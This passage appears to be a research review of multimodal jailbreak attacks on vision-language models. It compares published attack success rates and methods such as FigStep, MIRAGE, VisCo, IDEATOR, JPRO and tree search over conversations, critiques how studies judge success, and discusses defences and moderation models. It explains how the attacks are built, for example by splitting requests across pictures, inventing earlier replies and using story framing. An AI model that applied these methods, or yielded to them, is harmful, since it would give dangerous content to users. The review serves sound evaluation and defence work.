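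| Attack success rate (%) | LLaVA-1.5 | Llama 3.2 Vision | Qwen3-VL-235B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 15.0 | 0.0 | 4.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| FigStep | 42.2 | 50.4 | 25.8 | 3.4 | 0.0 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 30.7 | 35.5 | 2.3 | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| HADES | 78.3 | 75.5 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| MML | 0.0 | 27.2 | 70.6 | 97.8 | 60.4 |

The three older attacks worked well on LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023, but had almost no effect on GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model's age only partly explains the difference. Llama 3.2 Vision came out in 2024, the same year as GPT-4o, and refused every direct request, yet HADES succeeded against it 75% of the time. Its refusals of text requests evidently did not extend to images. By contrast, HADES succeeded only 2.4% of the time against the first Qwen-VL, which is as old as LLaVA-1.5.

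MML shows the opposite pattern. It failed completely on LLaVA-1.5 because the model couldn't decode the disguised text, even though direct requests worked 15% of the time. Anyone who tested only with MML would have wrongly ranked LLaVA-1.5 the safest model in the table.

Models' inability to process some inputs had already distorted earlier results. CogVLM answered only 8% of direct harmful questions in Gong and colleagues' tests, mostly because it handled text-only prompts badly and would reply that the image contained no such information. HADES also became less effective on LLaVA-1.5 when it moved the keyword from the text into the picture, because the model misread some of the words. A test that records only success or failure can't distinguish these cases from refusals. The judge needs a category for answers that misunderstand the request, and the tester should check that the target can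 do the same decoding task with harmless content.

The MML figures for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are identical to those Wang and colleagues had published for one version of the attack, so *TreeTeaming* may have copied them instead of rerunning the test. If so, a different judge scored them. The pattern doesn't depend on these figures, since MML also scored 70.6% on Qwen3-VL-235B and 81.8% on Google's open Gemma 3 model, and at most 1.8% on three older open models.

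A change of judge can make an attack seem to have weakened with age. Gong and colleagues reported 88.2% for FigStep on the larger LLaVA-1.5 model. *TreeTeaming* reported 42.2% for the same model and question set, also with five tries, but with responses judged by an automatic safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, instead of human readers. Even direct requests to GPT-4o succeeded 28% of the time in Gong and colleagues' test on 50 questions and 0.2% of the time in *TreeTeaming*. Comparing FigStep's original 88% with its later 3.4% on GPT-4o would therefore greatly exaggerate the decline.

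Three of the ten SafeBench topics are legal, financial and health advice, which many people would not consider harmful. Most of FigStep's remaining successes on GPT-4o were in these topics. Wang and colleagues found that it succeeded on 82% to 90% of questions in those three and averaged about 7% in the other seven.

### Images against matching text

To find out whether an image helps an attack, researchers need to compare the image attack with an equivalent text attack. Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues made this comparison in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (May 2026), using four attacks on six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The first attack encodes the request in symbols and supplies a key. Two others replace an object or a word in a picture and rely on the surroundings to suggest the original. The last asks the target model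 to work out the missing idea from analogies. The attack goals came from HarmBench.

Three language models judged each answer on a scale from 0 to 3, where 0 is a refusal, 1 a misunderstanding, 2 a partial answer and 3 a complete and usable one. The majority score counted, or the lowest score if all three differed. All three judges agreed on 84.3% of answers. Of the disagreements, 3.8% were between refusal and full compliance, and far more were between misunderstanding and compliance. Two of the judges, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, were also targets in the study.

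A goal counted as a success if any of five attempts scored 3. This rule substantially raises the measured success rate of some attacks. The symbol attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 on 15.1% of goals with one attempt and 40.9% with five. The study used the 40.9% figure as its main example of a gap between text and images, because the text version reached only 10.7%.

The other results are much more mixed. The study allows 23 comparisons between an image attack and its text counterpart on the same model. The image version did better in 11 and the text version in 12.

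| Best-of-five success rate (%), image / text | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols with a key | 40.9 / 10.7 | 8.2 / 5.7 | 97.5 / 89.3 | 86.2 / 86.8 |
| Replaced object | 4.1 / 8.1 | 11.5 / 16.9 | 52.0 / 58.8 | 35.6 / 29.5 |
| Replaced word | 12.9 / 8.1 | 14.4 / 16.9 | 32.8 / 58.8 | 51.5 / 29.5 |
| Analogies | 13.8 / 39.6 | 13.2 / 24.5 | 52.2 / 67.9 | 29.6 / 51.6 |

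Azulay and colleagues conclude that safety training on text doesn't automatically extend to images. Their results support this for some models and attacks, but don't show that models are generally more vulnerable to image attacks than to text attacks. Analogies worked better as text on every model with results for both versions, and models misunderstood the visual versions more often. The researchers point out that some attacks may have failed because of the models' weak visual reasoning, not their safety.

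The study also ran the older attacks on the new models, and some still worked. FigStep reached only 3.8% on GPT-5.2 but 45.9% on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 49.1% on Qwen3-VL-235B. The three kinds of image from MM-SafetyBench scored between 33% and 49% on Qwen3-VL-235B, where *TreeTeaming* had measured 2.3%. The two studies used different goals and judges, so neither number establishes how vulnerable that model is. But a developer can't safely drop an old attack from its tests just because another laboratory found that it had stopped working.

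### Simple changes to images and sound

Kumar, Jena and colleagues (2025) also report uneven safety training as their main finding in *Beyond Text*. The researchers, who all work at the security company Enkrypt AI, tested 1,900 harmful prompts on four vision-language models and three models that accept audio. Their image attacks included FigStep and a variant that splits the written request across several pictures. For the audio attacks, they converted the prompts to speech and made simple changes, such as adding an echo or altering the pitch.

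Success rates depended heavily on the subject of the request. Against Meta's Llama 4 models, FigStep succeeded on 9.1% of general harmful prompts but on 75% of prompts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. The split-picture variant succeeded on up to 40.8% and 89%, respectively. On the same specialised topics, success rates against GLM-4.5V and GPT-4o peaked at between 17% and 24%.

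The models had the same weakness with audio. With an echo added, spoken prompts on those specialised topics succeeded 75% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 74% against GPT-4o's audio version, while most audio attacks on general harmful topics succeeded less than 10% of the time. Unaltered speech succeeded on 25% of the specialised prompts against GPT-4o's audio version, so part of the weakness came from using speech instead of text.

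GPT-4.1 alone judged the answers, and it decided only whether each one was inappropriate. The 89% therefore doesn't measure how often the model gave information that would help someone build a weapon. Kumar and colleagues also acknowledge that the lower scores of GLM-4.5V and GPT-4o may reflect overcautious answers, which would make those models less useful for harmless questions too.

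## Attacks that exploit the target's own reasoning, 2025

FigStep and HADES put the forbidden request, or its key word, in a picture for the target to read. In 2025, several research groups instead split the request across a series of pictures or messages and left the target to piece it together.

### How MIRAGE builds a request

The clearest example is *MIRAGE* (You, Hooi and colleagues, 2025). A language model rewrites each harmful goal as three short descriptions, one of the environment where it happens, one of the character who does it and one of that character's activity. The image generator Stable Diffusion then turns each description into a picture. No single picture is meant to reveal the goal.

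The attacker shows the target one picture per turn and withholds the written descriptions, because models recognise harmful text more readily than harmful pictures. The attacker also gives the target a role in a story and asks it to work out what the pictures mean together. The target is asked to answer with an account of past events, which makes harmful content look like part of the story instead of advice. Earlier text attacks such as PAIR also used role-play.

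MIRAGE, short for "Multimodal Immersive Reasoning and Guided Exploration", guides the target through a fixed series of steps. The target's replies don't change the next picture or prompt, so the program doesn't explore as its name suggests. After a refusal, it moves on to the next goal, whereas PAIR and TAP use the refusal to revise the prompt.

The researchers did the exploring themselves in advance, comparing five roles for the target and between one and five pictures. On HarmBench goals with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the target, the success rate rose from 12.3% with one picture to 65.6% with three, but only to 67.0% with four or five. They chose the role and number of pictures using the same collections of goals as in the main results, which probably inflates those results a little.

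### What MIRAGE's tests found

The study tested three open models (LLaVA-Mistral, Qwen-VL and InternVL) and three closed ones (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4V and Grok-2V), all now several generations old. The attack goals came from RedTeam-2K, which has 2,000 harmful queries in 16 categories, and from 320 HarmBench queries. The study compared MIRAGE with four earlier image attacks: FigStep, the MM-SafetyBench attack, HADES without its gradient strip, and Visual-RolePlay, which shows the target a picture of a character to imitate.

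MIRAGE succeeded on 43% to 66% of goals, depending on the model and the collection. It beat all four earlier attacks in 11 of 12 comparisons and lost narrowly to HADES in the other. The paper claims a gain of up to 17.5% over the best earlier attack, but that figure doesn't match its results, where the largest lead is 25.4 percentage points, for Grok-2V on RedTeam-2K, and the average is about 10 points.

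The component tests, run on the three open models, are more informative. Averaged over both collections, a direct request with a blank picture succeeded 8% of the time, MIRAGE's story in text alone 36%, and the full attack with pictures 47%. Most of the improvement over asking directly therefore came from the story rather than the images. Sending everything in a single turn lowered the success rate by 14 points on average, more than removing the pictures (11 points) or the role (10 points). Adding the written descriptions to the pictures also lowered it by about 10 points, which supports the decision to leave them out.

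The researchers also tried a simple defence. When a conversation looks suspicious, a separate vision model describes the pictures, and the system adds that description to the target's instructions. With the better of two vision models, BLIP-2, MIRAGE's success rate on HarmBench fell by 11 to 16 points, to between 29% and 40%. This is close to the text-only story's rate, so the defence seems to have removed the advantage of using pictures but not the effect of the story. The researchers did not adapt the attack to the defence, and they report no test of how the defence affects harmless conversations.

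### What a toxicity score misses

MIRAGE judged answers in two stages. Perspective API, a Google tool for moderating online comments, gave each answer a toxicity score from 0 to 1. People then read the answers that scored at least 0.5 and decided whether each one actually addressed the harmful query. This review removes false alarms, such as a grim story with no harmful information, but it can't catch harmful answers that scored below 0.5.

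There may be many such answers, because the tool measures toxicity. Perspective API's *Using machine learning to reduce toxicity online* defines a toxic comment as one so rude or unreasonable that it may drive people out of the conversation. An insult with no practical use fits that definition well, but clear, polite instructions for a dangerous task don't, even though they are among the worst answers a jailbreak can produce.

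MIRAGE's true success rates may therefore be higher than the reported ones. The comparison with other attacks could also be biased in either direction, since an attack that produces dramatic stories may have more of its answers reviewed than one that produces dry lists. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective API will shut down after December 31, 2026, and other researchers will then be unable to repeat the measurement with it.

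### VisCRA, VRSA and VisCo

*VisCRA* (Sima, Cong and colleagues, 2025) started from the HADES pictures. Asking a model to reason step by step about a picture made HADES more successful, but if the model described the harmful part in detail early on, it often detected the harm and refused. VisCRA therefore covers the part of the picture most relevant to the request. It finds that part by checking which image tokens get the most attention from an open model, Qwen2.5-VL, as that model begins its answer. The target then has to infer what is hidden before it deals with the request.

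On the 750 HADES test cases, VisCRA raised the success rate against GPT-4o from 9.6% to 56.6%. The rate reached 76.5% against Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on part of MM-SafetyBench. Choosing the right area to cover helped, but the two-step request helped more. On the self-harm cases, GPT-4o gave harmful answers 7% of the time under plain HADES, 38% under VisCRA with a randomly placed cover, and 53% under the full attack. The target may not have had to infer much, because the keyword that HADES writes into the picture stayed visible in the researchers' tests of the cover.

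*VRSA* (Zhao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) breaks a request into a sequence of four pictures and, unlike MIRAGE, revises the sequence before using it. A language model picks a suitable scene, refines it up to three times, and then rewrites any step that doesn't follow from the others. VRSA also redraws any picture that doesn't match its description. The feedback for these revisions comes from helper models, so VRSA searches for a coherent story without gaining any information about the target's defences. It then joins the pictures into one image, together with text for each step.

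On 350 SafeBench questions, VRSA succeeded 52% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and between 60% and 63% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The best earlier attack in the comparison reached 41% to 51% on these four models. GPT-5 mini scored the responses, and a score of at least 4 out of 5 counted as a success. The evidence for the individual revision steps is thin because the researchers tested them on only 50 questions. One step raised the success rate from 58% to 62%, a difference of two questions.

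VisCo, from *Visual Contextual Attack* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), uses a language model to write three fake earlier exchanges in which the target appears to have already discussed the harmful topic in connection with the picture. The final prompt can then refer to things in the picture instead of naming them. To check that this prompt still matches the original goal, the program tries it on a model without safety training and rewrites it if the answer is off-topic. The target receives the whole conversation at once, so the attacker needs an interface that accepts invented model replies, which developer interfaces often do and ordinary chat apps generally don't.

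VisCo succeeded on 85% of MM-SafetyBench questions against GPT-4o, compared with 22% for the benchmark's own attack. But VisCo was counted as successful on a question if any of five attempts got the top score. On a smaller set of 50 questions, it succeeded on 76% with five attempts and 50% with one. Without the invented conversation, the single-attempt rate fell to 36%. Miao and colleagues also require the picture to be essential to the request, an idea that *Visual Exclusivity Attacks* later combined with a trained attacker.

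### Does better visual reasoning make models easier to jailbreak?

Sima and colleagues draw the broad conclusion that models become more vulnerable to jailbreaks as their visual reasoning improves, which they describe as a fundamental trade-off. Their main evidence is a comparison of three ordinary vision-language models with four versions that other developers had trained further to reason.

| Success rate on the HADES test cases (%) | HADES | VisCRA |
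|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL (base model) | 30.3 | 79.7 |
| MM-Eureka-Qwen | 32.2 | 79.3 |
| R1-Onevision | 65.1 | 83.2 |
| InternVL2.5 (base model) | 26.3 | 61.2 |
| MM-Eureka-InternVL | 34.6 | 66.3 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision (base model) | 3.2 | 69.5 |
| LLaVA-CoT | 25.3 | 79.9 |

All four reasoning models were more vulnerable to HADES than their base models, but the increase ranged from 2 to 35 percentage points. MM-Eureka-Qwen barely differed from its base model under either attack. The study doesn't measure how well each model reasons about pictures, so it can't show that models become more vulnerable as they get better at it. The comparison for LLaVA-CoT also depends on an unusually low success rate of 3.2% against its base model, Llama 3.2 Vision. *TreeTeaming* measured a 75.5% success rate for HADES on that base model with five tries, while five independent tries at 3.2% would give only about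 15%.

The hardest target in the study, OpenAI's o4-mini, was itself a reasoning model. It gave harmful answers to 0.4% of the HADES cases and 11.7% of the VisCRA cases. Sima and colleagues mention that it has reasoning-based safety monitors. The paper's abstract omits the o4-mini results and lists only the higher rates for three other closed models.

### Better decoding or weaker refusals

Even where reasoning models are more vulnerable, the cause may not be a loss of safety. As MML's failure on LLaVA-1.5 showed, an attack that hides its request works only if the target can decode it. If *d* is the share of attacks that the target decodes and *c* is the share of decoded requests that it answers, then

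$$\text{ASR} = d \times c$$

If a weak model decodes 20% of attacks and answers 90% of those, the attack success rate (ASR) is 18%. If a stronger model decodes 90% and answers 50% of those, the ASR is 45%, even though the stronger model refuses far more of the requests it understands. A low decoding rate, *d*, may also explain why VRSA's success rate fell when the researchers used too many pictures. They attributed the drop to the target losing track of the request.

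In *Think in Safety*, Lou, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a test that helps separate the two explanations, although they designed it for another purpose. Jailbreaks succeeded about 11.5 percentage points more often on average against the 11 reasoning models they examined than against the base models. For some of the models, they then replaced each picture with a caption written by a larger model, so the target no longer had to interpret the picture itself.

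With pictures, MM-SafetyBench attacks succeeded 48% of the time against Kimi-VL and 61% against its reasoning version. With captions written by another model, the rates were 58% and 56%. Captions also shrank the gap between Llama 3.2 Vision and LLaVA-CoT from 34 points to less than 2. Better picture decoding by the reasoning models would explain both results, since the gaps nearly disappeared once another model had done the decoding. It can't explain the results for R1-Onevision, which was 13 points more vulnerable than its base model with pictures and 17 points more vulnerable with captions.

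R1-Onevision seems to have lost some of its refusal training. In *SafeMLRM*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in most of the five reasoning models they tested, and called it a "reasoning tax". They sent each model image attacks and harmful requests in plain text, which need no decoding. A judge model rated the harmfulness of each response from 0 to 5. The table shows the average rating over ten MM-SafetyBench topics, before and after the reasoning training.

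| Reasoning model | Plain text, before → after | Image attack, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | 1.5 → 3.6 | 3.6 → 4.2 |
| MM-Eureka-Qwen | 1.5 → 3.2 | 3.6 → 3.9 |
| Mulberry-Qwen | 1.2 → 3.3 | 3.9 → 4.3 |
| Mulberry-LLaVA | 1.7 → 3.4 | 3.8 → 3.7 |
| Mulberry-Llama | 2.3 → 2.0 | 2.5 → 3.4 |

In four of the five models, harmfulness rose much more for plain text than for image attacks. Harmfulness had less room to rise under image attacks, but visual reasoning can't explain why the models failed to refuse plain-text requests. The more likely cause is that the extra training weakened the models' earlier tendency to refuse. The exception, Mulberry-Llama, became slightly safer on plain text and clearly less safe on images, which better decoding could explain.

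These ratings cover the models' written reasoning as well as their answers, but base models produce no separate reasoning. When Fang and colleagues checked the answers alone, the success rate was still about 26 points higher than for the base models, compared with 31 points higher for the full responses.

### The same model with reasoning on and off

Comparing a base model with a retrained version mixes the effect of reasoning with the effect of retraining. Newer models allow a cleaner test because users can switch reasoning on or off without changing the weights. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Two Modes*, ran this test on two small Qwen3.5 models and a small Gemma 4 model. On a difficult set of harmful image-and-text requests, the attack success rate was 14 to 22 percentage points higher with reasoning on. About four to six times as many requests got a harmful answer only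 with reasoning on as got one only with reasoning off.

This is the best evidence that reasoning itself can make a model less safe. In one example, the model refused immediately with reasoning off, but with reasoning on it came to treat the request as acceptable. Lou and colleagues had seen the same behaviour in 2025, when models reasoned that a harmful request must be educational or a joke. The test doesn't rule out better decoding as an explanation, because a model that reasons for longer may also understand more of the hidden requests. All three models are also small, so the effect may be larger or smaller in the largest models.

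### When reasoning helps a model notice harm

Other studies found that reasoning made models safer. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, gave OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini more time to reason, without training them against the attacks. Success rates fell for many kinds of attack, often towards zero, though with important exceptions. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) extended this work to open models and white-box image attacks, and proposes that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already robust. If so, o4-mini could benefit from reasoning even if a small open model with damaged refusals does not.

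The evidence that reasoning helps vision-language models notice harm is weaker than some have claimed. Lou and colleagues tested models on requests that look harmless until the model considers the image and text together. On one set of these requests, Kimi-VL-Thinking had a safety score of 36%, compared with 25% for its base model. But LLaVA-CoT and R1-Onevision scored 10 and 13 points lower than their base models on the same set, and no other reasoning model gained as much as one point. Kimi-VL-Thinking was also more vulnerable than its base model to all three sets of jailbreaks.

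Models sometimes correct themselves. Fang and colleagues found that about 17% of harmful reasoning ended in a safe answer. On FigStep, though, Lou and colleagues found that all five models they examined went from safe reasoning to a harmful answer at least twice as often as the reverse. *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that wrote harmful content in their reasoning, recognised it and left it out of the final answer. A judge that reads only final answers would count those cases as safe, even if the user can see the harmful reasoning.

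Pictures seem to weaken this kind of safety reasoning. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) tested three reasoning models on 100 FigStep requests, accompanied by written safety guidance. Attacks on LLaVA-CoT never succeeded when the harmful instruction was in text, but succeeded 51.5% of the time when it was in the picture. The other two models had gaps of 14 and 19 percentage points.

More visual processing can also make a model safer. In *When Think-with-Image Meets Safety*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) had models use an image tool, such as an object detector, on a harmless task before giving them a harmful request. Across seven models, the average attack success rate fell from 42% to 28%. A text-only conversation before the request had almost no effect. The researchers replaced the tool's output with noise on one model, and most of the benefit remained, so the content of the output can't explain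 most of the benefit there. They attribute the effect to a change in the model's internal state after it calls a tool.

Training can also remove much of the added vulnerability. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) reports that guiding the first few steps of a model's reasoning restores safety without hurting performance, which is evidence against a fundamental trade-off. Wang, Yang and colleagues trained their three models with reasoning on and off together, and penalised harmful reasoning even when the final answer was safe. The gap between the two modes shrank to 3 to 4 points, and the models kept their general abilities. However, the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that they answered in both modes fell by 5 to 8 points.

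## Attackers that write images and text together, 2024 to 2026

Unlike PAIR, which learns from refusals of its text prompts, FigStep and MIRAGE apply the same procedure to every goal and don't learn from refusals. To do so with images, an attacker must be able to examine the picture it just sent and replace it with a new one. Open vision-language models can examine the picture, and diffusion models can generate a new one from a written description.

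### IDEATOR's write, draw and revise loop

In *IDEATOR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), the attacker is a vision-language model that receives the goal and writes a text prompt and a description of an image. Stable Diffusion 3 draws the image, and the program sends the image and the text prompt to the target. In the next round, the attacker receives the image and the target's reply, writes a short analysis of what to change, and produces a new text prompt and image description. As in PAIR, the attacker sees the history of earlier attempts but the target does not. None of the models needs special training.

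The program can use its queries to start separate lines of attack or to revise each line over several rounds. The main setting allowed seven lines of three rounds each, or at most 21 queries per goal. Wang and colleagues used MiniGPT-4 as the attacker because its language model, Vicuna, seldom refuses to write attacks. MiniGPT-4 was also the main target.

IDEATOR succeeded against MiniGPT-4 on 94% of 100 goals from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and needed 5.34 queries on average. People read the answers and counted only those that were relevant and usable. The MM-SafetyBench attack reached 66%, and the best white-box attack also reached 94%. However, MiniGPT-4 was easy to attack, since it answered 35% of the requests with no attack at all.

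The number of attempts explains much of the 94%, as the success rates for smaller settings show.

| Success rate (%) | 1 line | 3 lines | 5 lines | 7 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 45 | 64 | 78 | 85 |
| 2 rounds | 55 | 76 | 87 | 92 |
| 3 rounds | 68 | 80 | 90 | 94 |

With a single query, IDEATOR did only 10 points better than asking directly and 21 points worse than the MM-SafetyBench attack. With three queries, revision did slightly better than starting again, as one line of three rounds reached 68% and three fresh attempts reached 64%. With more queries, fresh attempts did at least as well, with seven single-round lines (7 queries) reaching 85% and three lines of three rounds (up to 9 queries) reaching 80%. Differences of a few points mean little with 100 goals, but these results give no evidence that learning from a refusal works better than starting again.

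Wang and colleagues also sent the images and text from each attack separately. Images alone succeeded on 85% of goals and text alone on 86%, so each was nearly as effective as the two together. The target refused the text more often than the images on crime, while the images were worse than the text at drawing out hate speech and self-harm content.

### Transfer and VLBreakBench

Pixel attacks had mostly failed on models other than the one they were built on. IDEATOR's attacks use ordinary pictures and words, which any capable model can interpret, and they transferred much better. Its attacks built against MiniGPT-4 succeeded on 82% of goals against LLaVA, 88% against InstructBLIP and 75% against Chameleon, a Meta model with a different design. The MM-SafetyBench attack succeeded on 46%, 29% and 22%, respectively. Part of the gap could come from the number of IDEATOR attacks tried for each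 goal, which the study doesn't report.

Because the attacks transferred, Wang and colleagues could turn them into a fixed test set, VLBreakBench, with 3,654 image-text pairs covering 916 harmful requests. For the harder part of the set, they replaced the attacker with Gemini 1.5 Pro, ran it against GPT-4o mini, and kept three pairs per request. In early 2025, these pairs worked 46% of the time against GPT-4o and 20% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

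The image-and-text pairs worked 72% of the time against GPT-4o mini, even though the researchers had selected them for succeeding against that model. More than a quarter evidently failed when repeated. Chance can explain part of this, since a model may answer a request once and refuse it the next time. A stricter judge may explain the rest. The judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, had also helped write the attacks and was one of the 11 models tested.

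### JPRO's four agents

IDEATOR uses one model to plan, write and learn from failure. *JPRO* (Zhou, Bai and colleagues, 2025) splits the work among four agents, which are general-purpose models with different instructions.

The planner picks from a library of broad approaches and writes five plans for each goal, specifying what the image and the text should each contribute. The attacker carries out a plan in a conversation of up to seven turns. The modifier checks whether each generated picture fits the plan and, if it doesn't, has an image-editing model correct it. The verifier scores the target's reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness and for relevance to the goal, and suggests changes. The conversation continues unless either score falls, in which case JPRO starts that plan again. An attack succeeds when a reply scores 5 on both.

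On RedTeam-2K, JPRO succeeded on 61% of goals against GPT-4o and 65% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. IDEATOR succeeded on 51% and 57%, and MIRAGE on 16% and 40%. All the methods used GPT-4.1 to write their attacks. JPRO led IDEATOR by an average of 13 percentage points across six targets and two collections of goals.

Zhou and colleagues attribute this lead to cooperation between agents, but they don't report giving the two methods the same number of queries. JPRO's five plans of seven turns allow 35 turns, not counting restarts, while IDEATOR's usual limit is 21. The table shows JPRO's success rate against GPT-4o on the same goals with smaller limits.

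| Success rate (%) | 1 turn | 3 turns | 5 turns | 7 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 plan | 6.5 | 13.5 | 19.1 | 22.5 |
| 3 plans | 14.0 | 24.1 | 33.1 | 43.4 |
| 5 plans | 15.5 | 34.1 | 47.3 | 61.0 |
| 7 plans | 14.8 | 37.9 | 49.2 | 61.3 |

JPRO reached 43% with 21 turns, split into three plans of seven. If IDEATOR ran with its usual settings, it did better with the same number of turns. JPRO had another advantage because GPT-4o both guided its search and judged the final answers, whereas IDEATOR's attacker never receives a judge's score.

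Later turns helped JPRO more than they helped IDEATOR, probably because a JPRO conversation can build on earlier turns, whereas IDEATOR's target starts fresh every time. With JPRO, one plan of seven turns scored 22.5%, compared with 14.8% for seven plans of one turn. Going from five plans to seven added almost nothing, perhaps because the library had no more distinct approaches.

The verifier's advice raised JPRO's success rate by about 11 points, from 50.4% without any guidance to 61.7% with advice on both relevance and harmfulness. Advice on relevance alone gave 52.2%, and advice on harmfulness alone gave 58.7%. Without the modifier, attacks took more turns, drifted further from the plan and succeeded less often overall. When the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B replaced GPT-4.1 as planner and attacker, JPRO's success rate on HarmBench goals against Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 67% to 59%, slightly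 below the 61% that IDEATOR had reached with GPT-4.1.

Zhou and colleagues also tested a defence that used GPT-4o to screen for four of the library's approaches. This defence cut JPRO's success rate on HarmBench by more than half, to between 28% and 35%. They emphasise the attacks that still got through, some of which mixed several approaches. They don't report how many harmless requests the screen blocked.

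### Monte Carlo tree search over conversations

When a score falls, JPRO restarts the plan and loses the good turns along with the bad one. Monte Carlo tree search, which the Go program AlphaGo used to choose moves, can return to an earlier turn and continue differently from there. Huang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LLaVAShield*, used it to generate harmful conversations to train a moderation model.

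Each node in the tree is a conversation up to a certain turn, and each child adds one exchange. The search repeats four steps.

*Selection.* The program starts at the root, the empty conversation, and keeps moving to the most promising child. It stops at a node that has room for another child or has reached the turn limit. At node *v*, it chooses the child *u* with the highest value of

$$\text{PUCT}(u) = (1-\beta)\,\frac{Q(u)}{N(u)} + \beta\,\hat{B}(u) + a\,P(u)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(v)}}{1+N(u)}$$

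*N* counts the visits to a node and *Q* is the total reward from those visits, so *Q*/*N* is the average reward. *B̂*(*u*) is the best score found anywhere below *u*, and *P*(*u*) is the score of the conversation at *u* itself, both rescaled from 0 to 1. The first two terms favour branches that have done well (exploitation), and β sets the balance between the average and the best result. The last term favours branches with few visits (exploration), and *a* sets its strength.

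In the expansion step, the attacker writes one new turn, using text and optionally pictures. The target replies, and the judge scores the target's replies so far on a scale from 1 to 5. This exchange becomes a new node.

*Simulation.* The attacker and target continue from the new node for up to *k* more turns. The program doesn't add these turns to the tree. It uses only the last score, *s*, to calculate the reward

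$$z = \frac{s-1}{4}$$

A score of 1 therefore earns nothing and a score of 5 earns 1.

During *backpropagation*, the program adds *z* to *Q* and 1 to *N* for the new node and every node above it, and updates their best scores.

Here is one cycle with invented numbers. The root has three branches and six visits, with β = 0.5, *a* = 1 and *k* = 1.

| Branch | Visits *N* | Total reward *Q* | Best score *B̂* | Own score *P* | Exploitation | Exploration | PUCT |
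|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.306 | 0.931 |
| B | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.204 | 0.579 |
| C | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.612 | 1.112 |

A has the best results so far, but the program selects C because it has visited C only once. C has no children yet, so selection stops there. The attacker adds a turn, the judge scores the conversation 3, and the exchange becomes node C1. In the simulation, one more exchange raises the score to 4, so the reward is (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75.

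The program now updates the path back to the root. C1 has one visit and a total reward of 0.75. C has two visits, a total of 1.25 and a best score of 0.75, and the root has seven visits. C's PUCT value becomes 0.688 + 0.441 = 1.128. This is higher than A's 0.956 and B's 0.595, so the next cycle returns to C. If the simulation had earned no reward, C's value would have dropped to 0.816 and the next cycle would have gone to A.

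TAP deletes weak branches permanently, while this search can return to B later, as the root's visits increase. But a branch whose own score is 1 has *P* = 0, so it gets no exploration bonus, however rarely the program has visited it. The search is therefore unlikely to return to a conversation that starts with a firm refusal.

Huang and colleagues limited the search to two children per node, ten turns per conversation, one simulated turn and 30 cycles, and stopped early if a conversation scored 5. The attacker could rewrite a refused turn up to three times. A full search therefore takes about 60 calls to the target if it refuses nothing, and up to 240 if it refuses everything.

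Across the seven models tested, the search's success rate ranged from 52% for GPT-5 mini to 100% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, with 74% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 98% for GPT-4o. It isn't clear what score counted as a success. In a separate test against GPT-4o, only 77% of goals reached a score of 5.

To measure how much the images contributed, the researchers selected individual turns from successful conversations and sent the text again without the images. The average score fell by 0.375 points. That probably overstates the effect, because the turns came from conversations that had already worked, and some would have scored lower on a second try even with the images.

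### The moderation model

The search covered 348 harmful goals, with GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B as targets. Huang and colleagues kept 756 unsafe conversations, often several for the same goal, because different routes exposed different weaknesses. Most of the pictures came from web searches, and only 52 were generated. They added 2,000 safe conversations from an existing dataset and 1,728 altered copies, including some with harmful answers replaced by safe ones.

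They then trained LLaVAShield, a model with 7 billion parameters, to read a whole conversation and rate the user and the assistant separately. It also names any policy each one violated and explains its ratings. On 330 test conversations, it caught 92% of the unsafe users, with no false alarms, and 88% of the unsafe assistants, with very few false alarms. GPT-5 mini, the best of the other models, caught 61% and 64%. Meta's moderation model Llama Guard 4 caught 8% and 17%.

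The test conversations came from the same sources as the training data, so LLaVAShield may partly have learned to tell the two sources apart. It still caught many attacks from other sources, including 88% of 600 text attacks made with another method, compared with 54% for GPT-5 mini. But it also raised many more false alarms than GPT-5 mini. On 1,000 harmless conversations between real users and chatbots, it flagged the user in 15.1% and the assistant in 13.0%, compared with 3.8% and 8.3% for GPT-5 mini. On a set of single image-text requests, its published scores imply that it flagged about 35% of the safe ones, while GPT-5 mini flagged about 2%.

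Huang and colleagues consider the rate of false alarms on real conversations low enough for practical use. But wrongly flagging one user in seven would be a serious problem for a public chat service, where nearly all conversations are harmless. A service could use LLaVAShield to choose conversations for a second check, but could hardly rely on it to block them. The researchers also don't report testing the tree search against a system protected by LLaVAShield.

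### Advancing, regenerating and stepping back

Choi, Zhang and colleagues (February 2026), in *Multi-Turn Adaptive Prompting Attack on Large Vision-Language Models*, describe an attack that revises a conversation without building a tree. They start from the finding that adding pictures can make an attack less successful. Chain of Attack, a text method that plans a conversation in advance, succeeded on an average of 71% of HarmBench goals across three open vision-language models. Adding a generated picture to its turns lowered the average to 57%. Most of the drop came from Llama 3.2 Vision, which often recognised the harmful pictures.

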